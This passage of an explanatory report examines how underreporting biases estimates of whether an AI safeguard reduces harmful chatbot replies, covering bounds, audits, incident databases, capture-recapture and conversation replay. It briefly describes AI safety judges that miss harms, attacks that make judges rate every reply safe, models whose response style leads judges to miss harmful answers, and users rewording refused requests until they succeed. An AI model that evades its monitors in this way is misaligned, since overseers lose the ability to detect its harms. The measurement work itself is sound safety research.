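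An easier approach is to read the 5,200 flagged conversations and remove the false ones, so that the log's only remaining errors are missed harms. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025), a paper on surveys about welfare benefits, points out that the analyst then needs only the rate of missed cases, whereas errors in both directions may require two rates. In the example, reviewers would remove about 600 of the 1,200 entries and 400 of the 4,000. The remaining logged rates are about 1 and 9 per 1,000, and their ratio of 0.11 is correct provided the log misses harms equally often under both models.

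*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) derives bounds for a true rate when some recorded variable changes the outcome but not the errors in recording it. If the choice of model were such a variable, the share of harms reported and the share of harmless conversations falsely flagged would each be the same with and without the safeguard. The first share could not be below the higher logged rate, 1%, and the second could not exceed the lower one, 0.2%. The paper's formulas then put the true harm rate between 0 and 20% with the safeguard and between 0.8% and 100% without it.

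If the errors are equal, the sign of the difference is certain even though these ranges overlap. The true difference then equals the logged one divided by (s + specificity − 1), which is at most 1. The true difference is therefore at least 8 per 1,000 in favour of the safeguard, however bad the reporting. The company's case depends on whether the errors are equal.

### How a safeguard changes what gets logged

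Developers often use the same classifier to block harmful replies and to log them. Suppose a model produces 12.5 harmful replies per 1,000 conversations and the classifier catches 10 of them. While the classifier only keeps records, the log shows 10 per 1,000. The company then lets it block what it catches, and the harmful replies that reach users fall by 80%, from 12.5 to 2.5 per 1,000. If the log counts only harmful replies that reached a user, it now shows none, an apparent fall of 100%, because the classifier misses the remaining 2.5. If the log counts each block as an incident, it still shows 10, and the measure appears to have had no effect.

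Refusal training can have a milder form of this problem, even though it is not a filter. If the developer used the classifier's verdicts to train the model, the model will mostly have unlearned the harms that the classifier can detect.

A safeguard can also make failures harder to recognize. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested AI models that developers commonly use to judge whether a reply is safe. Small changes, such as a different style of output, raised the share of harmful replies the judges missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Attacks aimed at the judges made some of them classify every harmful reply as safe. If the log records 80% of harms without the safeguard but only 56% with it, because the replies are more polite, the true ratio is 0.2 × 0.80 / 0.56 = 0.29, and the logged 80% reduction becomes 71%. The reduction would vanish only if the reporting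 rate with the safeguard fell to 16%.

Such a low rate is more plausible when users are trying to get around the safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, in adversarial tests. The paper warns that a model can appear robust because its response style leads judges to miss harmful answers.

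A refusal may also change whether users add reports to the log. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes undergraduates who reworded their requests after ChatGPT said it could not do something, and one who insulted it and left. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. Neither study measured reporting, but rewording and leaving could both plausibly reduce it. Someone who rewords a forbidden request until it works has no wish to complain, and someone who leaves in annoyance will not come back to report a bad answer from earlier in the conversation. Other annoyed users may file a complaint about the refusal itself, which adds a false report.

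Publicity can make a safeguard look less or more effective than it is. If a company launches the guarded model with an appeal to report problems, its users may report a larger share of harms. Suppose the appeal raises their reporting rate from 30% to 60%, while the rate for the old model stays at 30%. The true ratio is then 0.10, so the safeguard's group has 90% less harm rather than 80%. News stories about the dangers of the old model would have the opposite effect.

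| What happens | What changes in the log | Reduction according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks what it catches, blocks not counted | Lower reporting rate with the safeguard | Too large |
| Classifier blocks what it catches, blocks counted | More false reports with the safeguard | Too small |
| Remaining failures are subtler | Lower reporting rate with the safeguard | Too large |
| Refused users leave, or reword and succeed | Lower reporting rate with the safeguard | Too large |
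| Users complain about refusals | More false reports with the safeguard | Too small |
| Launch publicity invites reports | Higher reporting rate with the safeguard | Too small |
| News coverage of the old model | Higher reporting rate without the safeguard | Too large |

Several of these can happen at once, so the direction of the bias can't be determined from the log alone. I think the more worrying ones lower the reporting rate when the safeguard is in place, because they are side effects of the safeguard working as intended and make it look more effective than it is.

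Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this using biology questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The study measured accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Based on an AI judge's raw verdicts, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. After the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with a 95% interval far from zero.

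The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this index, so a small index magnifies any mismatch between the models many times over. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

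### Reporting errors in a staged rollout

A randomized offer of the guarded model solves the problem of users' choice. It doesn't solve the problem of reporting. Jiang and Ding (2020), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, worked out what happens to the usual estimate for compliers, the users who take the guarded model only if they get the offer. Their first theorem covers errors that are nondifferential, meaning that they depend on whether the conversation was harmful and on nothing else, including the offer and the model. If only the outcome has such errors,

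effect among compliers = estimate from the log / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Errors in the outcome pull the estimate toward zero but do not change its sign. In the rollout, the estimate from the log was −0.006. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, the true effect is −0.006 / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about −0.0075.

When the error rates are unknown, Jiang and Ding derive sharp bounds by the same kind of reasoning that gave the 0.998. The logged rates in the groups that the rollout can distinguish are 0.2% for always-takers, 1.6% for never-takers, and, for compliers, 0.2% with the safeguard and 0.8% without it. The reporting rate must be at least the highest of these, 1.6%, and the false-report rate can be at most the lowest, 0.2%. The divisor is therefore between 0.014 and 1, and the effect among compliers lies between −0.006 / 0.014 = −0.43 and −0.006. The −0.43 bound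 is absurd, but the −0.006 bound is useful because it means that equal underreporting cannot have created the benefit.

Jiang and Ding also reanalysed the Indonesian vitamin A trial. If errors in the survival records were nondifferential, the effect among compliers lies between 0.003, the usual estimate, and 0.252. The upper end requires the records to have caught only 1.4% of deaths. That figure is the recorded death rate among children who were assigned the supplement but never received it, so the records could have missed that many deaths only if nearly all of those children had died, which nobody believes. Sampling error widens the range to between 0.001 and 1. The range still excludes zero, unlike the Balke-Pearl bounds for the same trial, which concern all children and allow for defiers.

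Nondifferential errors in the outcome also do not weaken the tests of an instrument. In an experiment that sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging flu shots, such errors could explain the data only if one of the accuracy rates were 100.4%. Jiang and Ding therefore conclude that the assumptions about the instrument were false.

All of this fails if the offer changes reporting. For that case, another theorem in the article corrects each half with its own error rates before taking the difference. The errors may also depend on the model used, but the formula needs only the average rates in each half. Write v1 and v0 for the reporting rates with and without the offer. With no false reports,

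effect of the offer = 0.0034 / v1 − 0.0070 / v0.

The effect is zero when v1 / v0 = 0.0034 / 0.0070, or about 0.486. If harms in the half with the offer reach the log less than 48.6% as often as harms in the other half, the offer has increased harm. The redesigned screen that hid the report button and halved the number of reports would put this ratio at about 0.5, just above the threshold.

Reporting may depend on the model itself instead of on the offer. Separating the logged harms by model gives

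effect of the offer = 0.0012 / s1 − 0.0048 / s0,

and the sign is lost once s1 falls below 25% of s0. In the plain comparison the limit was 20%. Randomization thus provides no extra protection against this flaw. The rollout is slightly easier to overturn, because the logged reduction among compliers is 75%, not 80%.

Small differences in false reports can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose specificity is 99.9% in the half with the offer and 99.5% in the other half, perhaps because the classifier often misclassifies the old model's chattier replies. Sensitivity is 0.8 in both halves. If the true harm rates are 3.0 per 1,000 with the offer and 2.5 without it, the log shows 3.4 and 7.0, respectively. A company cannot make the two models' failures equally easy to notice, but it can prevent part of the problem by giving both halves the same report button, classifier and review schedule,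 and by having reviewers check the flags without knowing which half they came from.

### When the record of the model is wrong

Most research on misreporting concerns errors in the treatment, not the outcome. Treatment errors are less of a problem for a chat company, since its servers normally record which model answered. But the treatment can still be recorded wrongly if a router switches models within a conversation, the analyst infers the model from a release date, or the data come from a survey that asks people what they used.

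In an ordinary comparison, nondifferential errors in either D or Y shrink the estimate. In a rollout, however, Jiang and Ding find that errors in D inflate the estimate for compliers, because the analyst divides by the difference in uptake, which those errors shrink. If the log named the right model in 95% of conversations under each model, an estimate of −0.006 would correspond to a true effect of −0.0054. Errors in recording who received the offer would not inflate the estimate, because they shrink the difference in outcomes and the difference in uptake by the same proportion.

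The main danger is that the record of the treatment may depend on the outcome. In *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, Imai and Yamamoto study a 2004 national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where randomly assigned leaders moderated 148 group discussions about public spending. Researchers wanted to know whether groups adopted their leader's preferences, but they did not ask the leaders about those preferences until about a week after the meetings. By then, a group might have changed its leader's mind, or the leader might have reported the group's decision as his own preference to look effective.

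Errors like these can exaggerate an effect. Even under the strongest assumptions Imai and Yamamoto considered, the plain estimate was the highest value possible, and the bounds always included zero without outside information on what leaders had originally preferred. They therefore calculated how much misreporting each finding could withstand. On whether to fund clinics or hospitals, the estimated influence of leaders was 0.50, and it remained positive if the total probability of misreporting was at most 14.2%. On primary or secondary schools, the estimate was smaller, at 0.35, but it remained positive with more misreporting, up to 24.6%.

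Something similar could happen in a deployment log if a company moved accounts to the guarded model after a harmful conversation and the log stored only each account's current model. If this relabelled 1,000 of the 4,000 harmful conversations from the unguarded model, the logged rates would be 3.7 per 1,000 with the safeguard and 7.5 without it, and the difference would shrink from −8 to −3.9. Relabelling about 1,930 would remove the difference.

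The food-stamp studies show how much it can help to know even a little about the direction of errors. In *Identifying the Effects of SNAP (Food Stamps) on Child Health Outcomes* (Kreider, Pepper and colleagues, 2012), 45% of the children in households that reported receiving food stamps lacked reliable access to food, compared with 36% of eligible children in other households. Needier families are more likely to apply, and many recipients don't report it, so this gap doesn't show that food aid makes children hungrier. A comparison of another survey with official records had found that 12.0% of responses omitted benefits the family had received, while only 0.3% claimed benefits it had not.

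In the survey that Kreider and colleagues used, 46% of eligible households reported receiving food stamps, and official figures implied about 50%. If errors can go in either direction, many households could be misclassified despite this small gap, because false claims and omissions may cancel in the total. With such errors allowed, the worst-case range for the programme's effect on food insecurity was −0.900 to 0.900, nearly twice as wide as without errors. Ruling out false claims narrowed it to −0.489 to 0.599. Also assuming that families who take part would be worse off on average than those who don't, with or without food stamps, lowered the upper end to 0.198. Adding household income as a monotone instrument brought the range to −0.488 to −0.027, which suggests that the programme reduces food insecurity, although the 90% confidence interval still extended above zero.

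A chat company that knows only how many conversations each model served has the equivalent of the 50% figure. It also needs to know which model served each conversation, or at least that mistakes go in only one direction.

An instrument does not automatically correct this kind of misreporting. Acerenza (2023), in *Partial Identification of Marginal Treatment Effects With Discrete Instruments and Misreported Treatment*, returns to the food-stamp data, using differences in eligibility rules as the instrument. He warns that local politics may shape both the rules and people's willingness to admit receiving benefits, in which case the instrument is related to the reporting errors too. A notice announcing a guarded model could likewise change what users later say they used.

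Inferring the model from dates and places can also mislead. A company might compare how harm changed in countries that got the safeguard with how it changed in countries that did not. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, show that if some supposedly untreated units were treated, the benefit to those units is subtracted from the estimate. If the safeguard reached a few "untreated" countries early and worked especially well there, the comparison could make it appear to increase harm, even if it reduced harm everywhere.

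## Finding out how much goes unreported

A company can correct its log for underreporting only if it knows what share of harms gets reported. Public databases of AI incidents have grown quickly and are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they reveal little about how often it does. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, held 1,460 incidents, and that the OECD's automated monitor of news reports held 9,218.

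### From event to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who discloses it, the database has to capture that report, and the event has to fall within the database's scope.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user weapon instructions. The user is pleased, so the problem goes undetected unless someone else, such as a flatmate, sees the screen. The flatmate may blame the user rather than the chatbot. Even if he blames the chatbot, the user may have deleted the conversation. If a screenshot survives, it may never reach a journalist. If a journalist does write about it, the article may be in a language that no contributor reads, or an editor may decide that text nobody acted on is not an incident. If half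 of the remaining events passed each of these six filters, 1 in 64 would enter the database. If a safeguard then lowered the pass rate at two of the filters from 50% to 25%, the number of entries would fall by 75% with no change in harm.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain loudly. Slow or diffuse harms are mostly filtered out. Legal risk also discourages companies from recording harms at all. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company's written account of a harm can be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Companies therefore tend to collect complaints and bug reports without calling them harms.

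*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from three databases to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies themselves had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This isn't the reporting rate needed to correct a deployment log for underreporting, because companies have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and because all 1,901 incidents had already reached a public database. The number that never reached one is unknown.

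### Why counts cannot give an effect

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reported harms could mean worse systems, better detection, more reporting or twice as much use. Telling these apart requires a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Estimating a safeguard's effect requires separate denominators for use with and without the safeguard, as well as knowing which incidents happened with it.

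In the running example, suppose an outsider knows that 1,200 harmful conversations occurred with the safeguard and 4,000 without it, but not how many conversations each model served. If the guarded model served 600,000 of the million conversations, the rates are 2 per 1,000 with the safeguard and 10 per 1,000 without it. If it served only 100,000, the rates are 12 and 4.4 per 1,000, and the guarded model looks worse.

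The choice of unit also affects the measured rate. If 1,000 users have one conversation each and 10 of them obtain harmful text, the rate is 10 per 1,000 for both users and conversations. If refusals lead 100 of the users to open two more conversations each, and the same 10 users still succeed once, the rate drops to 8.3 per 1,000 conversations but stays at 10 per 1,000 users.

Public databases usually lack the split between guarded and unguarded systems as well. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records about AI agents, and the sources for 390 of them did not show how any safety control had performed. People also seldom report a control that worked, so controls appear in the catalogue mainly when they fail. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their records cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work.

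Other researchers also limit what they conclude from their data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 incidents involving children but reports only counts and avoids causal claims. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, describes its trends as only indicative because reporting is voluntary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually omit sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning or browser history, so the cause of even a single incident can be hard to establish.

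A raw count can also jump for reasons unrelated to harm. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for cases where chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among American users. The search found two such harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarized broad problems instead of single events. After the researchers removed such summaries and duplicates from the OECD's monitor, the number of separate cases there rose from one to three.

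### Correcting for use, delay and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies three corrections from disease surveillance. It estimates when incidents happened from when reports appeared, divides the incident count by a measure of use, and subtracts the part of the count that follows public attention, using Google searches as the measure of attention.

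The researchers could check the public counts for driverless cars because California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Across 85 months, the correlation between incidents in the AI Incident Database and collisions reported to the state was 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using each source. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. News-based counts thus contained almost no information about the collisions, even for a technology that journalists follow closely.

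Each correction also depends on an assumption that is hard to test. Adjusting for delay puts reported events in the right month but cannot recover events that nobody reports. Adjusting for use requires a good measure of use, and for deepfakes Abraham and colleagues had to rely on how many people had bookmarked eight software tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adjusting for attention assumes that searches affect reporting but do not respond to harm. If a real rise in fraud leads more people to search Google, the correction removes part of that rise.

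Using these methods, they estimate that a TikTok policy from August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. A company might want to make this kind of claim about a safeguard. But the database recorded almost no deepfake incidents per month until 2023, so a few missing reports could change the estimate a lot.

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate harm and use separately for two years and compare their growth. For driverless cars, reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reported crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is the weak point, because the researchers scaled it up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. They took Waymo's share of all miles to be the average of 49% and 68%. The 68% is its share of crash reports, which would equal its share of miles only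 if its cars crashed as often per mile as other companies' cars. Using 68% alone would give roughly 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5, still lower than in 2024.

Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm is much less secure. They put the number of relevant American conversations at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the number with a bad response at 2.4 million and 4 million. Bad responses therefore rose 1.7 times while conversations tripled, and the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. But the researchers calculated the number of bad responses by applying OpenAI's published rate of undesired responses for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's own figures, so it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

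*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, uses a broader index. It divides an average of several indicators of trouble, including database entries, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, by an average of several indicators of use. The ratio fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Leaving out any one indicator gave a fall of between 69% and 89%.

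That check covers the choice of indicators but not a change in reporting. The 2025 ratio was 19.6% of the 2023 ratio, so the whole improvement would vanish if the share of problems that became visible had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, as AI failures become too routine to make the news. Their only comparison within a single company points to a smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by about 12%. This figure also partly depends on detection effort, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

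Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than levels because a stable bias cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. This is correct if the bias is stable. For a safeguard, the corresponding condition is that the reporting rate is the same with and without it, which a company can check in its own data.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of conversations and count the harms. Such an audit cannot cover conversations that auditors are not allowed to read, but for the rest it does not depend on anyone having already noticed a problem.

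An audit that finds nothing still gives an upper limit. If the harm rate is p, the probability that n random conversations contain no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,500 harmless conversations, an auditor can rule out a rate above 2 per 1,000 at 95% confidence.

Measuring a low rate takes far more reading. To estimate a rate of 2 per 1,000 to within a quarter, which means between 1.5 and 2.5, the company needs

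n = 1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0005² ≈ 31,000

reviews. What matters is the number of harms found, here about 61. At 10 per 1,000, about 6,100 reviews would give the same relative precision.

The company can save effort by sampling only conversations that are not in the log, because it already has the others. We again assume that all log entries are true harms. In the running example, 598,800 conversations with the safeguard and 396,000 without it are unlogged. If the sample from each group contains no harms, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the number of missed harms in that group, and therefore a lower bound on its reporting rate.

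| Reviews per group, none harmful | Most missed harms with the safeguard | Lowest reporting rate with it | Most missed harms without it | Lowest reporting rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,198 | 50% | 792 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 599 | 67% | 396 | 91% |
| 13,500 | 133 | 90% | 88 | 98% |

We learn less about the guarded model from the same number of reviews, because a few missed harms are a large share of a small total.

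Finding out which group has the lower harm rate takes far fewer reviews than measuring either group's reporting rate. The harm rate without the safeguard is at least the logged 10 per 1,000. The rate with the safeguard can reach 10 only if the log misses 8 harms per 1,000 conversations, and reviewing about 375 unlogged conversations from that group and finding no harm would rule that out. This would show that the group with the safeguard has the lower harm rate, but not that the safeguard caused the difference. If the audit finds a harm or two, the company needs a larger sample.

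A classifier could make the audit somewhat more efficient by selecting suspicious conversations. The company might read the highest-scoring 1% of unlogged conversations, about 6,000 for the guarded model, and find most of the missed harms there. It would still need to sample the other 592,800 at random. If all 3,000 conversations in that sample proved harmless, up to 593 missed harms could remain, almost as many as without the classifier. Harms that the classifier cannot recognize are also likely to be among these low-scoring conversations.

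Reviewers also make mistakes. In an audit of 31,000 conversations with 62 true harms, a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful adds about 31 false positives. Rereading every conversation marked as harmful removes most of these and takes little extra work. Harms that reviewers miss are harder to correct for. Hiding which model wrote each reply helps, although the style may reveal it.

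At three minutes per conversation, 31,000 reviews take about 1,550 hours. A large developer can afford that, but the staff who do this work may already be overloaded. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

### Comparing overlapping lists

A cheaper method uses lists that the company already has. Suppose its classifier found 120 harmful conversations and its users reported 90, with 30 on both lists. The classifier caught 30 of the 90 that users reported, or one third. If it also caught one third of all the others, the total must be

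120 × 90 / 30 = 360.

The two lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different conversations, so the company has found half. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went undetected.

It assumes that the lists are independent, so that a harm reported by a user is no more and no less likely than any other to trigger the classifier. An odds ratio measures departures from this. Let x be the number of harms on neither list. There are 30 on both, 90 on the classifier's list only and 60 on the users' list only, so

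odds ratio = (30 × x) / (90 × 60), and x = 180 × odds ratio.

| Odds ratio between the lists | On neither list | Total harms | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 270 | 67% |
| 1 (independence) | 180 | 360 | 50% |
| 2 | 360 | 540 | 33% |
| 4 | 720 | 900 | 20% |

An odds ratio above 1 is likely when some harms are obvious and others subtle, because users and the classifier will both catch the obvious ones. The ratio could fall below 1 if the classifier ends a conversation as soon as it detects harm, before the user has anything to report. The ratio can't be estimated from the counts alone. If the company can justify a range of 1 to 4, the total is between 360 (50% found) and 900 (20% found).

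Some harms may have no chance of appearing on either list, such as well-disguised weapon instructions given to a user who wanted them. We cannot estimate their number from the overlap between the lists. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records for their registry from 17 overlapping types of source and merged 115 duplicates, but they likewise warn that duplicates cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

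To evaluate a safeguard, the company has to do the calculation separately for the model with it and the model without it. Suppose both models produce the same three counts, 120, 90 and 30, but the odds ratio is 4 with the safeguard and 1 without it. The guarded model then has 2.5 times as many harms as the other. If the odds ratio without the safeguard stayed at 1, the ratio with it would have to be 9 to reach the running example's break-even factor of 5.

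A third list helps somewhat, because the company can check how the first two lists overlap among the harms on the third. The company still has to assume that the first two overlap in the same way among harms the third list missed. A random audit is a better second list than users' complaints, because the company selects what to audit at random. If an audit finds 40 harms and 20 of them are in the log, the reporting rate is about 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 35% to 65%.

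### Planting test cases

The company can also insert conversations it knows are harmful and count how many its system flags. If it inserts 200 and the system flags 160, the estimated detection rate is 80%, give or take 6 percentage points. This avoids searching through thousands of harmless conversations, and the company can repeat the test whenever the classifier changes.

Planted cases may well be easier to catch than real ones. Staff who write them know the policy and tend to produce clear violations, whereas a real user may spread a request over forty messages, mix languages or use slang that no tester knows. Copying real cases from the log doesn't solve the problem, because those are the harms the system has already caught. Reviewers may also recognize a test and read it more carefully.

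Planted cases also don't test whether real users complain, because the users in them are invented. The 80% therefore covers only the classifier and the reviewers.

If planted cases are easier to catch than real failures, their detection rate is an upper limit on the share of real failures that the classifier and reviewers catch. Suppose they flag 80% of planted cases both with and without the safeguard. Ignoring complaints, a logged rate of 2 per 1,000 then means a true rate of at least 2.5 per 1,000. This limit is useful for a single model but not for comparing two, because upper limits on two detection rates do not restrict the ratio between them. The real detection rates might be 70% without the safeguard and 20% with it, if the guarded model's remaining failures look more like ordinary helpful answers. The test is more informative if the company plants replies that each model produced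 when skilled testers attacked it, because these replies differ in style between the models, as the real failures do.

### Reporting rates for drugs and road crashes

Drug regulators have long relied on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with more thorough searches. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported.

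The 6% does not apply to chatbots, where a classifier can read every message. The spread is more useful, because two settings with the same kind of reporting system could have reporting rates that differ by a factor of 9, nearly twice the break-even factor. A company that has not measured its reporting rates should not assume they are similar for two models.

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, a report from the US road-safety agency NHTSA (Blincoe et al., 2023), estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Reporting therefore depends on severity. A device that turned every injury crash into one with only property damage would lower the reporting rate from 68% to 40%, so police records would show 41% fewer crashes even though just as many had happened. Similarly, a safeguard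 that makes harmful replies vaguer but no less frequent could reduce the number reported.

Operators of driverless cars must report many minor crashes, while human drivers often settle theirs privately, so comparing raw counts would overstate how dangerous driverless cars are relative to human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2024) at Waymo therefore used NHTSA's estimate of underreporting to raise the human rate of injury crashes. If 32% of these crashes go unreported, the correction divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

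Such a correction can change the result considerably. If a driverless fleet's injury crash rate were 80% below the corrected human rate, it would be 71% below the uncorrected one. The correction also assumes that a national estimate fits the cities where the cars drive. Researchers can rely less on the correction by counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed, because few of these go unrecorded. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is to ignore complaints and run one fixed classifier over every conversation with either model. Users' willingness to report then no longer affects the comparison, but the classifier may still recognize one model's failures more easily than the other's.

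### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union and a few American states have laws that require reporting AI incidents, but these laws would not reveal the reporting rate of a chat log.

| Duty | Who reports what | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | No public incident reports |
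| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers report serious incidents to national authorities | No public incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No public incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar group of developers and incidents | No public incident reports |
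| California's rules for testing driverless cars | Companies report collisions and miles driven | Counts and a denominator |

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. The date for high-risk systems is less clear. Santoro says EU incident reporting starts in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems, so it is worth checking the current text of the Act. Santoro also mentions reporting requirements in Colorado, whereas Mengesha and colleagues list only California and New York among the states as of May 2026. McGregor reports that members of Congress introduced a bill in June, H.R. 9333, that would define the kinds of AI incident and prepare for national reporting.

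Almost none of the harmful conversations in the running example would trigger these duties, because a policy violation in a chat is rarely a serious incident in the legal sense. The AI Act also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data. OpenAI publishes the number of notices it receives under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Trout and colleagues warn that several users may report the same incident and that the figures do not link the company's actions to particular notices.

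Experience in other industries suggests that lawmakers will have to choose what they want reporting duties to achieve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines nine industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and finds that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies accountable. It singles out the American aviation system, in which pilots and others report safety problems to NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity, so people trust it. But Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA itself says these reports cannot show how often problems occur.

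California's rules for driverless cars come closer to providing the data needed to evaluate a safeguard, because the same companies must report both their collisions and the miles they drive. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require each developer to publish, for every model, the number of conversations, the number of logged harms, and the size and results of a random audit of the conversations with no logged harm.

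## Replacing the unseen outcome by replay or randomization

An audit can show how much harm each model did among its own users, but not how much it would have done among the other model's users. The worst-case range for the effect is wide because these two rates, q1 and q0, are unseen. A language model's reply depends only on the text it receives, its settings and some randomness in the choice of words. A company that has stored a conversation can therefore replay the opening request to the other model and read what it writes, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug that a patient has already taken.

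### What a replay can and cannot reach

Replay works best for the next response, because the request is the same and nothing the user does afterwards matters yet. A single replay won't show exactly what the user would have read, since the model may answer differently each time, but this randomness averages out over 600,000 conversations.

Replay works less well on later turns, because each user message is partly a reaction to the model. Suppose the guarded model refuses a request and the user writes back that it is for a school project. The old model would have answered the first request, so the user would not have sent the second message. Replaying the old model from that point tests it on a conversation it would not have had. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue models, raises the same objection to learning from fixed, logged conversations.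 *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses replay to study how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, but defines those effects only for the user messages already in the transcript.

Replaying user messages from another model's conversation can substantially change a model's results. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users who reveal their requirements over several turns, tested this on cases in which one model passed and another failed. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of its failures became passes. When the passing model received the failing model's messages, 54.2% of its passes became failures. Reusing messages from a model's own earlier run changed only 3.6% of verdicts. Average pass rates differed much less, at 35.0% with replay and 36.5% in live conversations, which suggests that errors in the two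 directions partly cancel.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real role-playing conversations, kept the users' messages, and rewrote the character's replies to make them better or worse. Four models then continued the conversations. Better histories raised their scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered them by about 0.13. These effects need not cancel for a safeguard. If caution carries over as quality does, an old model that inherits the guarded model's refusals will behave better than it would have on its own, and the replay will understate q0.

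A replay can't measure injuries at all, because nobody reads the replayed text or acts on it. It also can't show what users would have asked the other model, or whether they would have left for a competitor.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked user messages at random from an existing model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. Once the newer model was in use, the same grader measured how often it actually misbehaved in each of these ways.

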